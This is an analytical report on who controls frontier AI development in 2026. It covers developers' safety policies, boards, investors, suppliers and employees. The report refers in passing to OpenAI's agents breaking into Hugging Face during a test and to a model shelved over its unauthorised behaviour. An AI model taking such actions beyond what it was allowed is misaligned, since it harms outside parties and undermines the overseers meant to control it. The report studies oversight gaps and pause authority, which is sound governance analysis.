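### Nesting a detailed diagram inside a coarse one

The main objection to a wide boundary is that it makes every finding vague. If a national diagram shows OpenAI as a single box, an analyst might conclude that regulators need better information about tests. That is probably true, but it doesn't specify what anyone at OpenAI should do, and it would not reveal the decision of 27 June. Carlucci and colleagues give much the same reason for limiting their analysis to the company.

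An analyst can draw different parts of the system at different scales. Leveson and Thomas allow a system to contain smaller systems and to belong to a larger one, and they recommend starting with an abstract control structure and refining it. An analyst can therefore draw the country with each developer as one box, then add the teams and tests inside a box only where the question requires that detail.

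The national and company diagrams must agree wherever an arrow crosses the edge of the company's box. If the national diagram shows an incident report reaching a regulator, the company diagram must show who sends it. California's reporting duty fails this check on the public record, because nobody outside the company can name the sender. The company diagram must also include the losses from the national diagram. If it includes only the developer's six losses, the analyst may overlook a decision that causes none of them but harms somebody else.

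## From safety policy to training run inside a developer

The sender of California's incident reports is not named, which is one of several gaps near the top of a frontier developer. Companies publish much more about the software that checks an AI agent's work than about who can order a model out of use. Carlucci and colleagues found this pattern by reading company documents as if they were plans for an unbuilt system. Their study covers a composite developer, so it is useful to check it against real companies' policies and what those companies did in 2026.

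### Reading company documents as a design

The method, STECA (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), comes from a 2015 MIT thesis by Fleming. It suits a system that exists only as a concept of operations, a document that describes how people intend to run it. The document should identify the controllers, what they are allowed to do and what feedback they will get. The analyst looks for incomplete control loops, safety responsibilities that nobody adequately covers, and controllers who need to coordinate but have no way to.

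Frontier developers don't publish a concept of operations. Carlucci and colleagues therefore wrote one for their composite developer, after sorting the available sources into four tiers:

1. Company documents, including safety frameworks, risk reports and system cards (the reports that accompany new models).
2. Laws in force, which here means California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice. Bills don't count, because they impose no control yet.
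3. Research on how developers work in practice.
4. Investigative journalism, whistleblowers' accounts and trackers of companies' conduct.

The first pass uses only the first two tiers. For each control relationship, the researchers record the controller, the control action, the controlled process and the feedback, and label each entry as stated, implied or absent. An entry is implied if the rest of the design would make no sense without it. They leave absent entries blank rather than guess. But if a practice is so common in the industry that not mentioning it is no evidence of its absence, they treat it as present and then ask who configures and audits it.

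The researchers then work out what would have to be true for the design to work. In the second pass, they check those requirements against the third and fourth tiers and mark each one evidenced, violated or unknown. They never change the design during this pass, so a newspaper story can't fill a gap in what companies have said about their own controls. When a requirement is marked unknown, a regulator can see exactly what to ask a company to disclose.

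One of the composite developer's rules lets a safety officer permit staff to use a new model before a full audit is finished. The first pass records the officer as the controller and the permission as the control action. No document describes how the officer learns whether the permission was a mistake, so the feedback entry stays blank. The design needs a feedback channel, so the channel counts as a requirement. If neither research nor a whistleblower's account shows whether one exists, the verdict is "unknown".

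### The gaps are near the top

The first pass produced 15 controllers, 21 control relationships and about 50 findings on whether the design was complete and consistent. Five of the controllers are AI systems, such as one that reviews changes to code. Four are infrastructure, such as the access controls on sensitive files. The other six are human: code reviewers, people who approve unusual commands, a small audit team, incident responders, an executive safety officer, and any employee who reports a concern.

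Four of the 21 relationships have no named controller, and five have no stated feedback. Three lack both, so six relationships are incomplete.

| Control action | Controller | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain the policy on what a model may access | None named | None stated |
| Assess catastrophic risk from internal use and write the quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires | None named | None stated |
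| Pause, restrict or reroute the use of a model | None named | None stated |
| Report safety incidents to the regulator | None named | The incident itself |
| Make scaling decisions, such as how intensively to train | Executive safety officer | None stated |
| Authorise temporary internal use before a full audit | Executive safety officer | None stated |

All six concern policy or executive decisions. Every relationship controlled by software has both a controller and a feedback channel, although the researchers had to infer some of the channels. The executive safety officer is the only named controller without any stated feedback, which is missing for both of the officer's powers. The officer clearly meets one of Ashby's four conditions for control, the ability to affect the process, but the public documents don't show how the officer learns the state of the process.

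The documents describe automated controls that restrict access, limit commands, test security-sensitive code and seal off the agent's working environment, but they don't identify who writes the policy each control enforces. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, and the documents don't show anyone checking the combined effect of a long series of individually reasonable changes.

At the composite developer, a named officer can allow wider use of a model before the audit. The developer can also pause or restrict a model, or hand its work to a weaker, trusted model or to people, if confidence in it drops far enough, but the documents don't name anyone who can make that decision. This is the finding with the most practical importance, because if a real company has the same gap, its staff will know whom to ask for permission to go ahead but will have to find out who can order a stop.

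This finding applies only to the power to pull back a model that is already in use, which has no named owner. Another row of the same table gives the safety officer authority to "authorise or restrict" capability levels, training intensity and the scope of deployment, so the officer can refuse permission in advance.

Carlucci and colleagues note that a company may not have disclosed every owner, so a blank in their table does not prove that a link is missing. But after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI promised to clarify who may pause an activity, which suggests that its staff had not always known and that its problem went beyond disclosure.

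A gap in the composite may also not exist at every company, and a power in the composite may exist at only one.

The composite's nine controlled processes include the agent at work, the company's code and the decision to deploy a model, but not the training run, which appears only as one of the things a scaling decision can affect. The chief executive isn't among the 15 controllers, and the board appears only as a body that oversees governance decisions. An outsider therefore has to read each company's policy separately to find out who outranks whom.

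### The written chain at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risk. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Its main instrument is the Risk Report, which describes the dangers of the company's models and explains whether the benefits justify them.

Internal experts draft the report, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. They also make the final decision on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints directors, only after making these decisions. The policy has no rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the officer.

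Anthropic's board and the trust receive decisions that others have already made, with one exception. The company may conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but still want to go ahead because its models add relatively little to the danger that competitors' models already create. The policy calls this a marginal risk analysis. If it plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report.

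The Risk Report addresses part of the criticism by Carlucci and colleagues, who worked from version 3.0. It gives Anthropic's two decision-makers on scaling evidence about the models, so they have a stated feedback channel.

The Risk Report is a slow channel, however, because Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. If staff start using a model internally between reports and the company determines that it poses significantly more risk than those already analysed, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination. The next Risk Report then reviews the decision to use the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also describes the company's review process before internal deployment, so the report is not the only check.

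The policy is vaguest about training. A Risk Report must cover released models and some that staff use internally, but need not cover models still in training. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" decisions about developing models, and the policy does not define "relevant". The policy says in several places that Anthropic would delay development or consider a pause, but it does not name the person who would halt a training run already under way.

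### The written chain at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the group can recommend approving a deployment, running more tests or strengthening protections. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The group therefore has no authority to hold back a model, and its recommendations act as feedback to the leadership in the control structure.

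OpenAI's framework constrains training more directly than Anthropic's policy does. It has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, so the framework can apply to a training run even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. But both thresholds depend on what a model can do, so a relatively weak model in a badly isolated test might cause harm without reaching either.

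Competitors can affect OpenAI's rules too. Fortune (2025) reported that, under the 2025 revision, the company would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above medium risk. A release by the least careful competitor can therefore change what both companies require of themselves.

In May 2026, OpenAI added a separate framework that explains how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach. Three months later, OpenAI reportedly dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the team's duties to other groups. This account comes from OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary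 of press coverage, so its details may be wrong. The advisory group is a different body, and the written chain could survive the change. The quality of what reaches the leadership would then depend on how well the other groups do the Preparedness team's former work.

Carlucci and colleagues cite version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Like Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, it calls for stronger security as models become more capable. The researchers also list the bodies that govern safety decisions. They name an officer, a board and a trust at Anthropic, and an advisory group and a board committee at OpenAI, but for Google DeepMind they cite only the framework. Their study therefore supports the claim that Google DeepMind has a safety policy, but it does not identify who recommends, makes or overrules safety decisions there.

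### Anthropic's withdrawn pause pledge

Anthropic's policy used to constrain training more strongly. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that in the first version, from September 2023, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, still reflected this approach. It allowed the company to deploy a model that was well short of the capability thresholds, or one that had passed a threshold once the required safeguards were in place.

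Anthropic removed the pledge in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. It explains that the overall risk depends on every developer, and that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company that paused would also no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to doing on its own.

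The company still promises to delay in two situations. Both concern what the policy calls highly capable models, meaning those that could replace Anthropic's research staff or sharply accelerate AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
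- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

The situation that seems most likely falls between these, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The policy does not require a delay in that case, although Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" one. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but this does not oblige it to pause, as its old pledge did.

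Anthropic's reasoning is coherent, because a pause by one careful company may well do little if its rivals use the time to overtake it. However, Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up a rule in response to a forecast, when it could have kept the rule and added an exception that would apply if the forecast came true. The change also reversed the default, since Anthropic previously had to show that its safeguards were adequate in order to continue, and now has to stop only if certain facts about its competitors hold.

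*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, discusses complaints from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, including the loss of the pledge. Calvin also objects that the separate framework Anthropic wrote to comply with the law contains nothing binding on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of decisions that had disadvantaged the company, including supporting SB 53 and delaying a model called Mythos. Those decisions are evidence of good intentions, but Anthropic could have decided each of them differently, and a pledge is most useful when the company no longer wants to keep it.

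The same people also help change the rules. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. Some changes strengthened outside checks, such as one in April that let the trust request an external review of a Risk Report. The July version revised the threshold for automated AI research, partly to specify that a steady pace of progress would not cross it, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. Anthropic publishes each revision and its reasons, so outsiders can at least see when the company changes its own limits.

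### What companies did in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and again in September, and Anthropic paused some of its training environments. Three other decisions that year affected a training run in progress, a finished model awaiting release, and a run that had not started.

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped the ongoing training run for the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, five days after it traced the intrusion to its own agents and about two months after the first warning. The question of whether to stop the test had first come up on 27 June, as a security alert rather than a finding about the model's capability, and people well below the leadership dealt with it. In the written chain, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides.

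The second decision was to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the halt to 28 September and attributes it to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI said it had to balance what the model could do against its unauthorised behaviour. This is close to what the framework describes, since information moved up from technical staff and the company held back a release. The account doesn't establish whether the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, which executive decided, or how long the concerns took to have an effect.

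The decision came in time to keep the model from the public. It is easiest to act before a release, because a release has a date and somebody has to approve it. But cancelling a release does not in itself end training or internal use, and the Hugging Face intrusion happened without any release.

Anthropic made the third decision. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. Press accounts differ on what Anthropic stopped. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) and KTVU describe a delay to training. The difference matters because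 a company can postpone a release while it continues training, whereas a delay to pre-training takes effect much earlier in development.

Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay. According to Mathur, the company had raised the security and alignment standards it wanted to meet before training the next generation of models. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety work and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Acting before anything went wrong was a considerable improvement on OpenAI's decisions that summer, each of which followed an alert.

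Anthropic did have new information about its pace of development that month. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) summarises a review of the company's internal data that METR published on 5 November. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. It concluded that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model, but that the pace could increase further. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, agreed with many of the conclusions. Anthropic had redacted a lot of the review, and McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check.

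Five days later, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with a bot as its credited co-author, quotes the filing. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current models. In documentation dated the day before, it had reported that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model at the time, had not met the threshold, though this assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

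Anthropic does not have to stop training when a model crosses the threshold. Under version 3.4, the most definite consequence is an external review, which is required if a Risk Report covers such a model and the public version omits important information. The reviewers may publish their disagreements, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead probably would not apply, because it requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, and Amodei says that leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

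The delay was therefore most likely a use of the company's discretion. It shows that Anthropic can slow down alone without the old pledge. It also shows that the company can do so in a close race, which weakens the argument for dropping the pledge. A six-week delay is only a modest test of that argument, because a long pause would hurt the company much more. Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Whether training stops would then depend on what the company believes about its own models.

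The table records the three decisions in the same form as other links in the control structure.

| Controller | Control action | Controlled process | Feedback | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stops a training run | The research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion | Evidence that its agents were responsible | Used |
| OpenAI | Shelves a release | GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' safety concerns | Used |
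| Anthropic | Delays the start of a training run | Its next frontier model | Its own assessment of security and alignment, with no incident reported | Used |

Anthropic may extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Under the policy, the company itself judges whether the progress is sufficient.

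## Investors, boards and chief executives

Anthropic's managers will decide in January whether to start training their next model. The directors, who depend on whoever elects them, could overrule the managers. Investors can also constrain a developer by withholding money, and suppliers can do so by withholding computing capacity.

The table lists the main powers at this level. It marks a power as unused if there is no public record of anyone using it.

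| Controller | Control action | Controlled process | Feedback | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Delays or stops training | Technical staff and their models | Internal risk assessments | Used |
| Board | Dismisses the chief executive, approves budgets | Management | Mostly management's own reports | Used |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Halts a release | OpenAI's models | Safety information given to the company's board | Held but unused |
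| Delaware and California attorneys general | Enforce OpenAI's undertakings | OpenAI's governance | Advance notice of major changes | Held but unused |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects directors | Anthropic's board | Advance notice of some board actions | Used |
| Investors | Attach conditions to funding, sell shares | The company's finances and legal form | Accounts and securities filings | Used |
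| Cloud and chip suppliers | Refuse capacity over safety | Training and customer services | Orders and payments | Held but unused |

### OpenAI's foundation and its promises to two states

OpenAI's board has used its strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, once. It dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). At the time, a charity controlled the business. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares, and Microsoft received about 27%. The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them.

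OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object, because both supervise charities. In return it gave them a set of undertakings, including these:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' returns.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board. It can require safeguards and can halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
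- The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including that chair, must be people who do not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

The first promise goes further than the ordinary duty of directors at a public benefit corporation, who only have to balance interests. The second adds a step to OpenAI's written chain of control, because the committee can stop a release that the leadership has approved.

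Halting a release is also the strongest measure OpenAI specified, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened during a test. The committee might have required better isolation for the test, but only if somebody had told it about the early warnings.

The foundation is also not fully separate from the company. When the new structure began, every foundation director except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board, so the foundation was overseeing a board made up of nearly the same people. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed, but he declined to say whether it had ever stopped one. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee has used this power.

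### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, which The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) describes as the largest initial offering on record. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, the company sets out five classes of stock:

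| Class | Holder | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, at most 49.9% of the total |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few matters |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | No votes, except where the law requires them |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |

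Public shareholders therefore cannot win a vote that the founders oppose. Any four of the seven founders decide how to cast the Class F vote (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they cannot reach a majority, the vote follows the split among Class A shareholders (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The Class F share lapses once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

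Because of the listing, investors also lost a board seat. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October, when holders of voting preferred shares elected one of seven directors. The founders' share now determines who fills every seat the trust does not fill.

The trust is supposed to represent the public. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. But NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. They would have to elect directors willing to do it, so the trust's majority on the board matters.

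That majority may be weaker than it looks. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a reposted news summary, reports that the trust freely chooses only three of the seven directors, not the four usually cited. It also nominates the seventh director, who could break a tie, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. One member of that committee is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that she can serve on it because Nasdaq exempts "controlled companies" from the rule that such committees be independent. If this account is right, two of the managers whom the board supervises could influence who casts the deciding vote.

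Vacancies can also weaken the trust's influence over the board. In October, one of the trust's four seats was empty, so it had chosen only half of the sitting directors. Since loops notes that the chief executive could break a tie, the trust could not count on winning a vote against management.

It is also unclear who can overrule the trust. Before the listing, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently override it under terms Anthropic had not published. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the registration statement that the founders can overrule it if employees join them. The trust seems well protected from outside investors but much less protected from the people who run the company.

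Mowshowitz also considers the trust a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Its current membership supports that view, consisting of a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. One seat is empty. The members may be good at judging a chief executive's honesty, but they would need help to judge a training run. The board does have a safety and risk committee, and the trust appointed both of its members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, to the board.

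### Laboratories inside larger companies

Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI have no equivalent of the foundation or the trust. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chairman and chief executive, holds about 60% of its votes, so he can choose the directors who supervise him. Elon Musk founded xAI as a public benefit corporation but dropped that status in 2024, and xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which he controls. SpaceX raised $75 billion in a share offering in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

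A parent company can constrain a laboratory directly. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind a more independent legal structure. The parent's board could order a laboratory to stop training. Because the rest of its business would keep earning money, the parent might survive a halt more easily than Anthropic or OpenAI would.

But if a controlling shareholder wants to go ahead, nobody above that person in the company can refuse. Four founders have to agree before they can use their controlling vote at Anthropic, while one person is enough at Meta. These parent companies can also pay for much of their AI work from advertising or other income, which makes it harder for outside investors to influence a laboratory by withholding money.

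### SoftBank's condition

The clearest case of an investor controlling a frontier developer is SoftBank's 2025 investment in OpenAI. SoftBank agreed to arrange up to $40 billion, including about $10 billion from other investors, but could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete its restructuring by 31 December 2025. OpenAI completed it in October, and SoftBank paid the rest of its share in December.

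SoftBank could withhold money if OpenAI did not restructure by a fixed date, and it had a clear test of whether OpenAI had complied. Few controls on AI safety are as well designed. But OpenAI had announced a plan to restructure before SoftBank made its offer, so the condition probably affected when OpenAI restructured more than whether it did.

The condition applied to OpenAI's corporate structure and did not require the company to test a model, add a safeguard or delay a release. The restructuring also removed a cap on what investors could earn, which gave them more to gain from rapid growth.

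SoftBank's condition may still have helped safety by accident. OpenAI had planned to end the charity's control of the business, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the two attorneys general. OpenAI had a strong reason to accept their terms because $20 billion depended on a deadline. The attorneys general used that pressure to obtain promises that SoftBank had not asked for.

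An investor could copy this method by, for example, making part of its funding depend on an outside audit. No major investor seems to have done so publicly. One obstacle is competition among investors. The anonymous STPA analysis, subtitled *What Will AI Do to Us?*, argues that if an investor refuses to fund a laboratory, a rival will fund it on easier terms. That is less true of a sum as large as SoftBank's, because few other investors could replace it quickly.

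### Suppliers that are also investors

Cloud companies can act much faster than shareholders. In January 2021, Amazon's cloud business gave the social network Parler little more than a day's notice before cutting off service. A frontier developer would find it harder to switch providers, because few companies have enough chips to train or run its models.

Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) lists Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI among Anthropic's suppliers. If several of them together refused to supply computing capacity, they could probably stop a training run sooner than any board could replace a chief executive.

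Suppliers have little reason to refuse a developer on safety grounds. A supplier that did so would lose revenue, could be sued for breach of contract, and might damage its own investment. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public offering, and The Tech Portal values the stakes of Amazon and Google at more than $100 billion each. Google and SpaceXAI also compete with Anthropic, so their refusal could look like, or be, an attempt to hold back a rival.

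Suppliers may also lack the information to use this power well. Orders and payments show how much computing a customer uses, but not whether a model is dangerous. Amazon once warned the government about an Anthropic model, which suggests a supplier with a safety concern may prefer to pass it to another controller.

### What directors and investors learn

Directors depend heavily on managers for information. At OpenAI, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee is entitled to the safety information that the company's board receives, but managers prepare much of it. Anthropic's trustees receive advance notice of certain key board actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The notice covers decisions, not the state of the models. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is a self-assessment, although the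 trust adds a commentary at the end.

Directors and investors get some information that management did not select. Financial auditors check the accounts, journalists talk to staff, and outside evaluators such as METR can publish criticism. In the Hugging Face case, part of the evidence came from the victim. A board could create more such channels by letting security staff report directly to a committee or by hiring its own evaluators.

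A company that sells shares to the public must by law report its results every quarter and tell investors about the main risks. Investors can sue over false or misleading statements. Managers still write the documents, but they have less freedom to leave out bad news.

Anthropic's listing has already led it to disclose information about safety, including in the November filing on automated AI research. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an earlier amendment disclosed the third-quarter results and added text on AI safety.

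Disclosure under securities law depends on what matters to an investor, so a dangerous near miss that costs the company nothing may not have to be disclosed. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's registration statement mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. A laboratory's problems may also be too small to appear in a large parent company's filings. Alphabet, for example, reports spending on Google DeepMind's general-purpose models within a broader category.

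OpenAI's investors will have to wait for this kind of disclosure because, as of December 2026, the company has not listed its shares, though Anthropic has. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, when CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026) gave its value as $852 billion, but it then delayed its plans. In November its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought it would be ready to list in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027* (2026).

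### Speed or caution

The main argument that investors push for speed is based on money that companies have already promised to spend. Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion of its purchase and lease commitments within twelve months. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, which covers those payments but falls far short of its total commitments. It therefore needs its revenue to keep growing, and better models are the obvious way to achieve that. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic tells investors in its registration statement that it will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research.

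*What Will AI Do to Us?* argues that companies raise money every quarter but amend their safety frameworks every year, and that the fundraising schedule takes priority when the two conflict. It offers no evidence for this, and Anthropic's five policy versions in six months do not fit an annual schedule. Frequent amendments could still be a response to commercial pressure, but the public record does not establish that.

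The opposing argument is that investors should want caution because a disaster would expose a company to lawsuits and drive away customers. Boeing's experience partly supports this. After two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people, shareholders sued the directors for failing to monitor aircraft safety. A Delaware judge let the case proceed in 2021, partly because the board allegedly had no committee responsible for safety and relied on whatever management reported. The case settled for $237.5 million. The settlement gives directors a reason to set up better feedback, but the threat of a lawsuit had not made Boeing's board do so before the crashes.

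Reputational concerns did not visibly deter investors from buying Anthropic's shares. On 10 November, the day it reported meeting its threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 a share. Eight days later it sold the shares at $83. Many things affect a share price, but investors who value a company by its rate of progress may well have read the report, though a safety warning, as a sign of future profits.

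Investors also have limited ways to demand caution. Selling is the usual way to object, but Anthropic's largest holders may have to wait up to a year to sell all their shares. Buyers have not insisted on votes either. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

The best evidence of caution after the listing comes from Anthropic, which had protected itself from its shareholders. On the first day of trading, Dario Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary over training and deployment and would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Eleven days later he announced the delay to pre-training. Public investors had no vote that could have stopped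 him from slowing down or speeding up.

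## Employees as informal controllers

Employees have no vote on whether a training run starts, but managers depend on them to write the code, run the tests and interpret the results. Carlucci and colleagues also count any employee who reports a model's worrying behaviour as a controller.

An employee who thinks a decision is unsafe has five main options.

| Action | Channel | Likely cost to the employee | Documented use |
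|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse work | A manager or project leader | Discipline, a worse job | Nine Google engineers, 2018 |
| Report inside | Incident staff, an anonymous channel, the board | Retaliation | OpenAI researchers' concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 |
| Disclose outside | Regulators, legislators, journalists | Dismissal, a lawsuit, lost shares | Complaint about OpenAI's contracts, 2024 |
| Petition | An open letter | Little if the employer agrees, more if it doesn't | "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 |
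| Leave | Resignation, sometimes with a public statement | Salary, unvested shares, access to information | Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI, 2024 |

Employees can refuse work or leave without anyone's consent, so both are control actions. Reports, disclosures and petitions are feedback, and they change nothing unless someone with authority responds.

Refusal works best when the people refusing are hard to replace. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that nine engineers in Google's cloud business had refused to build a security feature the company needed for sensitive military contracts. Google postponed the feature. There is no well-documented case of staff stopping a frontier training run this way.

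### The 2023 letter at OpenAI

Staff had their greatest known effect on a frontier developer in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs, unless the directors reinstated him and then resigned themselves. The letter appeared on 20 November, and late the next day OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Only one of the directors who had dismissed him kept a seat.

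The threat was credible because nearly everyone had signed and had another job waiting. Many also had money at stake, since a planned sale of employees' shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, was now in doubt.

The letter is good evidence that staff can constrain a developer, but not that they make it safer. They used their power against the board, which was the only body that could dismiss the chief executive. Future directors now know that most of the workforce could leave if they dismiss a chief executive.

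### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees who leave can speak more freely, unless they have signed an agreement not to. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and had threatened to cancel their vested shares, which they had already earned as pay, if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, refused to sign, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

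After the report, Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises. That July, according to *The Washington Post*, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators.

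The agreements had blocked a feedback channel without anyone outside noticing. A regulator that received no complaints could not have known whether staff had no concerns or could not afford to raise them. Public exposure led to the removal of the terms within days, but it happened only because someone was willing to risk a great deal of money.

### Two petitions in 2026

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter by employees of several frontier developers, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, and the number soon passed 1,200. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

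According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), the reason for going to the government is the same one Anthropic gave for dropping its pause pledge, that no company wants to slow down alone. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each does better by defecting. Employees at one company cannot solve this problem by persuading their own managers.

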